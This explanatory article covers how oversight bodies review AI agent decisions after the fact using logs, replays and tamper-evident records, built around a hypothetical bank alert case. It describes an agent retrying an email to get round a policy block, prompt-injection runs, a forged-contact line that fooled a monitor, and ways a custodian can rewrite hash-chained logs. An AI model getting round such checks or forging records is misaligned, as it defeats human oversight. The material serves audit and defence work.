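# Reviewing AI decisions after the fact: how oversight bodies use logs and replays

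## What after-the-fact review of AI decisions involves

After-the-fact review of AI decisions means examining what an AI system has already decided, using the records it left. Some of these decisions directly affect people, such as whether someone gets credit, a benefit or a job. Others are the many small choices made by an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over a series of steps by operating other software, sending messages or changing files. The oversight bodies that review these decisions include regulators, auditors, courts, internal review boards and invited outside investigators. The organisation that holds the records is called the custodian. It often also built or runs the system under review, which gives it an interest in the outcome. "Custodial review" has no settled meaning, but here it means review by a body that holds the records or has obtained access to them.

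In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to handle alerts from its payment-monitoring software. One alert concerns a customer's transfers. The agent looks up the customer's profile, checks the sanctions list (the people and firms the bank may not deal with), retrieves a risk score and dismisses the alert. Months later, investigators establish that the customer was laundering money, and a review board has to judge the agent's decision to dismiss the alert.

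### Before, during and after a decision

The bank could have required an analyst to sign off every dismissal before it took effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in that position to a gate, since no decision comes out without them. Alternatively, a supervisor could have watched the agent at work, with the power to stop it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, because the agent's decisions go through unless the supervisor steps in. A small design choice can turn one into the other. For example, a gate becomes a switch if the software no longer waits for approval but acts after a short time unless someone vetoes the decision.

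Someone who reads the agent's logs at the end of the day or week can change only later decisions, for instance by adjusting the system's settings or having it retrained, because the decisions in the logs have already taken effect. If the bank held all dismissals overnight and released them only after an analyst had read the batch, Baum and Laux would count that as live supervision with a lag, because the analyst could still stop each one. Conversely, an agent may ask for permission after it has already taken an irreversible step, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

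The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that real-time oversight can matter most when a decision could do serious harm, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for real-time measures, such as confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, for agents whose actions are irreversible.

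Agents make those measures hard to apply everywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and lists batch review alongside approval checkpoints and live monitoring. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the time she hoped to save. They also doubt that periodic review of overall patterns would be enough, because it is too coarse to show whether the agent respected her commitments to particular people. They propose that she set rules and escalation conditions in advance, inspect the logs and the agent's justifications afterwards, and revise the rules based on what she finds. On this view, the value of log review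 depends on someone acting on the results.

Later review is still needed when a person has to approve the AI's decisions. Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. A sign-off in a log proves that somebody approved a decision, but only a later reviewer is in a position to ask whether that person examined the case.

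### What later review adds, and what it cannot do

Some of the relevant facts are not available when a decision takes effect. In the bank's case, the laundering was discovered months later. Patterns also take time to form, so dismissing one alert may look reasonable until thirty alerts about linked accounts have been dismissed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of fairness between groups, which an overseer can assess only across many decisions, using data gathered over days or weeks.

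Assigning responsibility mostly happens after the fact. An agent's action may result from a user's instruction, a second agent, a third-party tool and a human approval, and each organisation involved may hold only part of the record. A live supervisor can stop a bad decision but can't remedy one that has already gone through. An investigator can later put the parts of the record together, and an oversight body with the right powers can then order a fresh decision, compensation, or a change to the process that went wrong.

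Reviewing a decision after the fact does not prevent the harm that prompted the review. Reviewers are also limited to the evidence that survives. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that later investigators cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured or protected. If a bank's software recorded that an AI agent consulted the sanctions list but not which name it searched for, an oversight board may never learn whether the agent searched for the right person. What to record therefore has to be decided long before anyone knows which case will matter.

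### Reviewability: borrowing from administrative law

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that organisations design automated decision-making so that others can review it later, a property they called reviewability. They modelled it on English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The judge generally examines how an official reached a decision, not whether the result was right. The judge checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, whether the official actually made the decision or handed it to someone else, and whether there was even an appearance of bias.

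This approach is attractive for machine learning because it developed around human decision-makers, whose reasoning is also opaque. To find out whether a system relied on an irrelevant factor, a reviewer can check which factors the designer selected, what data trained the model, what data went in for this case and which outputs staff relied on. Cobbe and colleagues argue that none of this requires understanding the model's inner workings. They are sceptical of efforts that focus on explaining the model, because problems often start in the system's purpose or in an assumption made during its design.

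For the bank, this means that whether the dismissal was proper is a separate question from whether the customer was guilty. The dismissal may have been proper even though the customer was guilty, if the agent made every required check and the information available that day pointed to an innocent explanation. If the agent had skipped the sanctions check, the dismissal would have been improper even for an innocent customer.

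Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, each with its own steps and records. The right-hand column shows how the stages apply to the bank.

| Stage | Steps | What the bank might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The reasons for giving alerts to an agent; the supplier's contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The past alerts used in testing; the rate of missed cases |
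| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The agent's lookups for this alert; what followed the dismissal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier audits; what the bank told its regulator |

A board that read only the third row might blame the agent for a risk threshold that a manager had chosen two years earlier.

Cobbe and colleagues base their proposal for what an organisation should keep on the political scientist Mark Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor owes an account to a forum, and the forum can question the actor and impose consequences. At each step, the organisation works out who will owe an account to whom. It then keeps information that is relevant to that relationship, accurate (which includes complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will receive it. A court assigning liability needs different information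 from an engineer checking a fault. Recording everything is a poor substitute because it exposes personal data and can overwhelm the reviewer. Organisations can also record too little because nobody thought a fact worth writing down, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. They also insist that records of a system in use show what actually occurred, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

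Cobbe and colleagues leave record formats to later guidance, and Brandes (2026) addresses them in *Record Sufficiency*. Under reviewability, the reviewer usually collates material from several stages. Brandes wants each decision to be intelligible from a single record, made when the decision was issued, together with the items that record cites. He draws his reason from American law, under which courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. A record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

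According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), if an AI model's reasons exist anywhere, they are in internal activity that people cannot currently interpret, so accountability for AI-assisted government needs a new kind of record. Reviewability avoids part of this problem by focusing on the decision-making process, and English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. But reviewability helps little when the complaint is that the system weighed the right facts badly.

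A more practical objection is that record-keeping changes how the people who do it behave. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping. Brandes notes in his summary of the survey that most respondents who saw a change thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. The objection is harder to dismiss because two of the three people who proposed reviewability worked on the survey.

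### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between auditing, auditability and accountability, which writers on AI often use interchangeably. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. An auditor then has three questions to answer: what happened, whether the system complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. Auditing is the work of answering these questions. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to answer them. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can establish compliance and assign responsibility for violations. Nian and colleagues break auditability into five conditions, covering actions, context, rules, responsibility and the integrity of the evidence.

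An auditor can still examine a system with poor auditability but will get fewer answers, and good auditability guarantees nothing if no one conducts an audit. Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly than Bovens does. They consider it achievable once an auditor can determine compliance and responsibility from the record, whereas Bovens also requires that a forum can pass judgement and that the actor may face consequences. Bovens's definition fits the bank better, because a review board that can identify a fault but has no authority to make anyone correct it can do little more than audit.

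In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most current agents. They found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who should review decisions, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule them. They also describe transparency alone as "publication without consequence" and warn against equating it with accountability.

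### Logs, transcripts and replays

A log is a time-ordered record of events, written by or about a system while it runs. A tool call is an agent's request to another program, such as a database query or an instruction to send an email. The transcript is the log of one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and returned results, plus its reasoning text if the custodian keeps it. A transcript can contain more than the model received as input at a given step. For example, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes software that replaces older exchanges in the model's working text with a summary.

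"Replay" covers several procedures, which differ in how much of the system runs again:

- In playback, the reviewer steps through the stored record and runs nothing.
- In a recorded-response replay, the surrounding software runs again, but the model and tool responses come from the log.
- In a controlled rerun, the model itself runs again on the same case, with its environment and tool responses held fixed.
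- In a live rerun, the model runs again on the same case with tools and data as they are now.
- A counterfactual rerun is a controlled rerun in which the reviewer changes one input to see whether the decision changes.

In playback and recorded-response replay, the reviewer studies the model's original decision. Reruns produce new decisions, which the reviewer then compares with the original.

Developers who work with coding agents use "review" in a narrower sense. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) defines post-hoc review as checking and correcting an agent's output after the agent has finished. A developer can do that by testing the code, without opening the transcript. The bank's board can't rely on the output alone, because it is one word, "dismissed", and the dispute is entirely about what led to that decision.

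### The steps of the bank's review

1. The board fixes its question: did the dismissal comply with the bank's alert procedure as it stood that day? The later discovery of laundering is the reason for the review, but the agent could not have known of it.
2. It obtains the transcript and stops any scheduled deletion. It also asks for the versions of the model, the software, the customer profile and the sanctions list that were in use at the time. How far it gets depends on its legal powers or on the custodian's cooperation.
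3. It checks that the records are complete and that nobody has altered them since.
4. It plays back the run and sets out the sequence: what the agent looked up, what came back, and what it did next.
5. It compares that sequence with each requirement of the procedure. Some requirements the agent kept and some it may have broken. Others may be undecidable, meaning that the record lacks the information needed to tell.
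6. It investigates why the agent dismissed the alert, using reruns where the stored material allows. A counterfactual rerun with a higher risk score, for example, could indicate whether the score mattered.
7. It examines a selection of other dismissed alerts, since the same fault may have let other customers through.
8. It assigns responsibility, which may fall on the supplier, on the manager who set a threshold or on the staff who maintained the customer profile. It then decides on remedies, such as reopening similar alerts or changing the procedure.
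9. It records its own work: why it opened the review, how it proceeded, what it found and who had access to the files. Cobbe and colleagues count audits among the activities that need records, so that a regulator or court can later review the board.

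## What the record of a decision must contain

To compare the agent's run with the alert procedure, the bank's review board depends on what the software recorded at the time. Nian and colleagues start from the finding a reviewer wants to reach and work back to the records it requires. In their framework, a defensible finding specifies the action under review, its context, the verdict under a stated rule, the responsible party, and how well the evidence is protected against alteration. The bank's board might find that the agent dismissed the alert on its first attempt and so broke the rule on approving high-risk dismissals. It might add that the manager who had switched off the approval step was responsible, and that the log entries carry signatures an outsider can check.

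Each part of the finding depends on a condition that the record has to meet.

| Condition | Reviewer's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity: the share of necessary fields that the log preserves, averaged over the actions that appear |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that a reviewer can identify from the log |
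| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Decidability rate: the share of rules that the log allows a reviewer to decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a fully recoverable chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | A four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures |

Nian and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs all five conditions, because any one can fail while the others hold. They do not count privacy as a sixth, since it limits what an organisation may record but does not help a reviewer reach a finding. They offer no formal proof that the five are enough.

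### Scoring the bank's log

The record must cover relevant actions such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not every internal state of the model. Suppose the bank's agent looked up the customer's profile, searched the sanctions list, retrieved the risk score and dismissed the alert. To reconstruct each action, the board needs the tool, the input, the result and the time. The log holds all of this except the name that the agent entered in the sanctions search.

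Action coverage is 4/4 because every action left an entry. Record fidelity is (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.94. Yet the board can't tell whether the agent checked the right person. Record fidelity gives each of an action's fields the same weight, so a log can score high and still lack the one field needed to settle a dispute. In the worst case, a log records only that the agent called each tool, which gives full coverage and almost no fidelity. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, similarly treats identifiers, timestamps and execution status as insufficient without the inputs and results.

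A phase is a run of consecutive steps of one type, such as a retry or an approval. In Nian and colleagues' example of the email that disclosed customer information, the log might omit that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those phases, an auditor can't distinguish a routine email from an attempt to get round the block. Phase coverage ignores length, so a log that covers 90% of phases could be missing a single step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore pair it with "gap burden", the total length of the missing phases.

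Phase coverage leaves an ambiguity, because a phase that is absent from the log may never have happened or may have happened without being logged. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, addresses the same problem for individual tool calls. Every attempted call should leave a permission decision in the log, and every executed call should also leave a start event and an end event. A reviewer who finds an executed call without a permission decision knows that something is wrong with the log or the software.

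*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) likewise separates the calls an agent proposes from those the software executes, and notes that a reviewer's file may contain information the agent never saw. In the bank's case, staff may have added a note to the customer's profile after the dismissal, so the log must preserve the profile as the agent received it.

To establish responsibility, the reviewer traces a chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person or organisation that set it in motion. The bank's chain might run from the alert software to the agent and then to the manager who authorised automatic dismissals. If the log identifies only the software and the agent, the dismissal adds nothing to attribution completeness, even though the board has recovered two of the three links. A separate metric, average chain depth, includes partial recovery.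 *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without test results, warns that audit logs may show a call but not the authority that permitted it.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when it meets a minimum score on each of these metrics and its gap burden stays below a maximum. They leave the thresholds to each deployment and give no guidance on setting them. They also have not measured all five conditions together on a working system, so the metrics are better treated as a checklist than as a tested scale.

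### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the bank requires an analyst to approve the dismissal of any alert with a risk score above 80, and this alert scored 91. The log contains every tool call, input, result and time, but has no field for approvals. The board can tell that approval was required, but not whether an analyst gave it.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide whether a rule was followed, and let *R* be all the fields that the log preserves about the steps bearing on that rule. A reviewer can decide from the log only if every field in *F* is also in *R* (*F* ⊆ *R*). Here *F* contains the risk score, the dismissal and the approval, but *R* contains only the first two, so the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate".

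The proof takes a few lines, and Nian and colleagues say it is "not a deep result". In practice, it means that recording more events cannot make up for a missing field. The bank could log ten times as many events and still be unable to decide the rule. The missing field would also make any other rule about approvals undecidable, such as a rule that the approver must not be the manager who set the risk threshold. If the procedure had ten rules and two concerned approvals, the decidability rate would be at most 0.8.

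The approval can appear in a separate entry from the dismissal, because *R* pools the fields from every relevant step. The board might also find the approval in the analysts' own case-management software, which would add to the record under review.

Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strict, because it gives each rule a fixed set of fields. If the alert had scored 20, the rule would not have required approval, and the board could have found compliance without the missing field. It is more useful to ask in each case whether the missing field could still change the board's finding.

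If the software always fills in the approval field when an analyst approves a dismissal, an empty field is evidence of a violation. If the format has no approval field, a board can't tell from the record whether an analyst approved the dismissal. A board that treated the missing field as a violation would wrongly accuse analysts who had given their approval elsewhere, and one that treated it as compliance would clear every unapproved dismissal.

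All of this applies only to rules that a machine could check. Some rules require judgement no matter how complete the log is, such as a rule that the agent may dismiss an alert only when there is a plausible innocent explanation. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

### Why an intact record may still not establish a legal fact

Suppose the bank now adds an approval field, and the entry for a later alert names an analyst and a time. A court wants to know whether a human could actually have stopped the dismissal. The court can't tell from the entry, even though nobody has tampered with it, because it doesn't show whether the analyst had authority over high-risk alerts or how long the analyst had before the dismissal took effect.

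In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that reviewers can use a record to answer a yes-or-no question about specific events and how they relate only if the record contains two things. The first is typing, which means labels that connect the recorded events to legal categories such as "protected data". The second is the relation on which the answer depends, for example that one message drew on a particular file, or that a permission was still valid when the agent used it. Janssen works through four questions that reviewers cannot answer from an ordinary action log.

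| Question | What the log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The legal category of the data, and whether the channel led outside |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Whether someone had the authority and the time to do so |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether information from the restricted source reached the recipient |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | Whether someone had granted it, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it |

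In Janssen's example of an information barrier, one agent reads confidential files about a deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. Each has permission for what it does. A breach occurs only if information from the files passes into a message. A log that lists only the reading and the sending would look the same either way, so no analysis of it could reliably tell a breach from an innocent coincidence.

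Janssen anticipates several objections:

- **The criterion may be trivial**, because the logs that organisations already keep may contain the labels and relations. Janssen proposes to settle this with an experiment. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using an action log, another using the log plus links showing where information came from, and the last using a record with both links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the last on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen has not yet recruited the panels.
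- **The law does not prescribe any such format.** Janssen agrees, and claims only that a record which cannot answer a question cannot serve as evidence that oversight was effective on that question.
- **A record with both features can still be false**, incomplete or selective. Janssen accepts this too. The criterion is a necessary condition, and meeting it makes a record readable but not honest.
- **Some information moves where no software records it**, as when a person reads one screen and types into another. Janssen limits the claim to flows that software can capture.

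Questions about fairness or robustness are outside the criterion, because they concern patterns across many decisions.

Janssen's argument is closer to Nian and colleagues' proposition than it may seem. If labels and relations count as fields, Janssen has identified two kinds of field that designers are likely to forget. The four examples prove little about real systems, because Janssen defines the ordinary log as one without these features. How much the criterion matters in practice depends on what actual logs contain.

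### What agent logs leave out

There is little direct evidence on this. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, but these are only an indirect sign of poor records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined the logs themselves in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from three public collections built for safety research. AgentDojo contains runs in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, STAC contains chains of harmless-looking steps that lead to a harmful one, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

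Explicit approvals appeared in 6 of the 483 STAC chains, 2 of the 571 R-Judge records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs. The collections recorded the order of the calls, but none had real timestamps or structured records of the affected system's state before and after an action. The recipient of a payment or message was identifiable in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of STAC chains and 5.8% of R-Judge records.

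Kekatos and colleagues then tested how these gaps affect a review. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. Existing monitoring software checked the recorded runs against the rules without running any agent again. AgentDojo contained no approvals, so the software flagged every action of a risky type. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). On the banking tasks, where legitimate users also make payments, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The software treated a missing approval as a violation, whereas Nian and colleagues would return "undecidable" if the log could not have shown an approval.

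Rules that used richer information were better at separating attacks from harmless runs. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks but also flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. That comparison uses only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. This gives some support to Janssen, because the improvement came from recording how the transfer related to earlier data.

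But an attacker can forge that relation. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line presenting the attacker as a known contact, the narrower rule cleared 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if the name came back in response to a lookup the agent had actually made. A log must therefore record which call produced each result. The fix worked on every attack they tried, but it would not stop someone who had compromised the tool that answers the lookup.

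Shah and Kathrotia cite the study as evidence that current agent logs omit key fields, but the study supports a narrower conclusion. Its recordings come from research tests, so they do not show how often a bank's logs lack approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so nobody could have approved anything after that. STAC allows further messages, and a search of the users' text found language granting permission in 39 chains, but that language came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

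For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, which tests airline and retail service agents that must ask the user before making changes. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. The lack of approvals is therefore a feature of tests built around attacks, not of agent logs in general, and adding an approval field achieves nothing if the process gives no one a chance to approve.

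Kekatos and colleagues propose that each log entry have twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, state before the action, state after the action, and a "trust domain" indicating how far to trust the source. The approval ID is the essential field for the bank's approval rule. The state fields would also show whether the alert was still open when the agent dismissed it.

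Shah and Kathrotia tested whether fuller records help to find the cause of a failure. They built 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them. Using a log of tool calls alone, their software identified the faulty step in 16.7% of the faulty runs. The figure rose to 98.3% when the record also covered what passed between the agent's working text, its memory and outside systems. Without the links showing which material each step drew on, it fell to 48.3%. These results probably overstate the benefit of the fuller record, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields meant to reveal them.

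### Whether a reviewer can find the evidence

A log may contain every necessary field and still be of little use if reviewers can't find them. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence could be found in the records of QuantHarness, their system for turning plain-language requests into trading strategies. The system stores what each stage received and produced, and the decisions to move from one stage to the next. They gave 44 run records covering 30 tasks to an analysis agent, an AI system that searches records for a reviewer. The agent had to return the exact location of each requested piece of evidence and a matching hash, a short code computed from the file's contents.

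The analysis agent saw each record in three forms. It found 100% of the requested evidence when the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, 43.2% when the same files were unorganised, and 27.6% when it had only the final files, without the intermediate steps. The fall to 43.2% is more interesting than the low score for the final files, because only the organisation changed.

Mao and colleagues also tried to replay the system's decisions. They reran its checks and used the model's stored recommendation to reconstruct whether the system should have accepted the strategy. This worked for all 44 organised records and none of the others.

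The test measured how well an analysis agent could find the right file, but an agent that finds it may still misread it. Human reviewers may cope with disorganised records better or worse than the agent did. The agent had the same lookup limit for every version, but the organised version had both grouping by stage and links between files, so their separate effects are unknown. All the records came from one system, whose designers also ran the test, and several covered the same task. The experiment is good evidence that organisation can matter a great deal, but it is a weak basis for estimating the effect at a bank.

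### The cost of recording more, and who decides what counts

Logging adds little computing time. Nian and colleagues report that one of their tools, which checks and logs each tool call before it runs, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Shah and Kathrotia's log entries averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand entries would take up about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the full text that the entries point to. Screenshots take up much more space, and a thousand of them can occupy hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

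Privacy is a more serious obstacle. The bank's transcripts would describe payments by many customers who had done nothing wrong, as well as the people they paid. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a proposal for linking an agent's claims to its evidence, recommends that organisations store only the passage an audit needs, restrict access to raw logs and limit how long they keep sensitive documents. It also warns that replacing a document with a hash does not make it anonymous, because a hash can still link records to the same source.

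Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as hashes that depend on a secret key, and the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. If the bank stored only a keyed hash of the name in the sanctions search, the board could use the key to test whether the agent had searched for this customer. If the agent had searched for someone else, the hash would not directly reveal who. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit.

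Someone also has to decide which actions are relevant, and the metrics depend heavily on that choice. Nian and colleagues leave it to "the deployment context", so in practice the custodian often decides. A bank that left blocked dismissals off its list of relevant actions could report full action coverage even if its log omitted every one. A reviewer should ask for the list before relying on the score. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Janssen notes that it does not, on its face, require the legal labels and relations that a finding may depend on.

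One practical method is to go through the procedure before deployment and list the fields needed to decide each rule. Doing so would have shown the bank that it had nowhere to record an approval. But this method only covers questions that somebody has turned into a rule. Investigators may later ask whether the agent treated customers of one branch more leniently, and the log may not include the branch. Cobbe and colleagues' approach, which starts from who will have to account to whom, is broader because it considers the needs of courts and affected customers as well as the compliance department.

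Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" for each system. It would disclose which actions and phases the system records, which rules a reviewer can check, how far the chain of responsibility goes, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. The custodian would still choose which events to record, but a regulator could see that the system doesn't record approvals and object before the first disputed dismissal.

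## Keeping records complete, unaltered and available

The board's findings also depend on whether the log has changed since the software wrote it. The bank controls the database that holds the log, so after the laundering came to light, an employee could change the alert's risk score from 91 to 19, and the dismissal would no longer appear to need approval. A storage fault or a routine deletion could remove the entry. Tamper-evident logging can let a reviewer detect such changes, though it can't prevent them.

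### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash, or fingerprint, is always the same for the same data, and a tiny change in the data gives a completely different one. With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

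fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Simple arithmetic can stand in for the hash function H. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of a sum, which is 31 times the previous fingerprint plus the alert's risk score. If the chain starts from 100, three alerts with scores of 34, 91 and 58 give the fingerprints in the third column. The last column shows the fingerprints after the second score is changed to 19.

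| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 134 | 134 |
| 2 | 91 | 245 | 173 |
| 3 | 58 | 653 | 421 |

If the employee changes only the score, a reviewer who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 173, while the log still contains 245. If the employee also replaces 245 with 173, the second entry passes the check but the third fails, because the software computed the third fingerprint from 245. The reviewer gets 421, while the log contains 653. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later fingerprint.

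That takes little time, since anyone can run the hash function. The rewritten chain then passes every check, and the only evidence of the edit is that the chain ends in 421 instead of 653. A reviewer will notice only if someone outside the bank kept a copy of 653.

Cutting entries from the end is even easier. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system for agents that work across organisations. It reports that, in a short test, the system's chain exposed changed entries and forged signatures, but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the bank removed the third alert, the first two would still form a valid chain. The outside copy should therefore include the number of entries as well as the latest fingerprint. Such a copy is called a checkpoint.

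### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A reviewer needs every entry to check a hash chain from the beginning. The bank would have to hand over a million alerts, most of them about innocent customers, to prove that one entry was genuine. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log.

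*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) gives an example with six entries. The first and second fingerprints combine into *h*₁₂, the third and fourth into *h*₃₄, and the fifth and sixth into *h*₅₆. Next, *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ combine into *h*₁₂₃₄, which combines with *h*₅₆ to give the root. To prove that the fourth entry belongs to the log, the bank supplies that entry together with *h*₃, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆. The reviewer then:

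1. computes *h*₄ from the entry and combines it with *h*₃ to get *h*₃₄;
2. combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄;
3. combines *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆ and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The proof needs only one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so about 20 hashes can prove that one alert belongs to a log of a million entries.

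The tree can also show that the bank has only added to the log. If a regulator kept the root from when there were four entries, *h*₁₂₃₄, the bank supplies *h*₅₆, and the regulator combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If the bank had changed any of the first four entries, the two would not match. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) says an untrusted log-keeper must be able to prove both that an individual event is still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions.

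### Signatures and copies outside the custodian

The bank signs checkpoints with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that checkpoint. An employee who can edit the database but doesn't have the secret key can no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed. The bank still can, because it holds the key.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when an operator keeps an append-only log within its own systems, reviewers still have to trust the operator. Shah and Kathrotia's design is not meant to protect against an operator who can rewrite the log. That may be acceptable for a company diagnosing its own faults, but an oversight body often needs that protection.

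The remedy is to lodge checkpoints with someone the custodian doesn't control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service, or to publish them on a blockchain. A checkpoint contains a fingerprint and a count, so lodging it need not disclose any customer's details. The bank can freely rewrite an entry until it lodges a checkpoint covering that entry, so if it lodges one each midnight, it can falsify the day's entries until then.

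The bank could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to a court, each with valid signatures. *NovaFabric* (2026) counters this with a system for sealing the records of agent runs, in which independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a design for network certificates in which witnesses sign only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one.

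Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hash protects their contents |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the record without relying on the original system |

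The scale does not require an outside checkpoint, so a log can reach level 3 while the custodian can still rewrite and re-sign it. A regulator should therefore ask who holds the keys and checkpoints, as well as which level the log has reached. Protection also covers only changes made after it is applied, so if the bank signs an old database today, the signature can reveal later edits but not earlier ones.

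The added processing time is a weak excuse for leaving logs unprotected. Aegis, which produces signed, hash-chained records, had a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the calls in its test took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Most of that time probably goes on other work, since it includes a network round trip, a risk scan and a policy check. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature and under 0.015 for a hash-chain update. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding events to a list, but still only 0.022 milliseconds per event. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports a total overhead of 2.7 milliseconds, including 0.8 for sealing a record. Developers measured these figures on their own prototypes.

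### When a valid chain contains false entries

None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the software around the agent write false records. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, 14 in which the software left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

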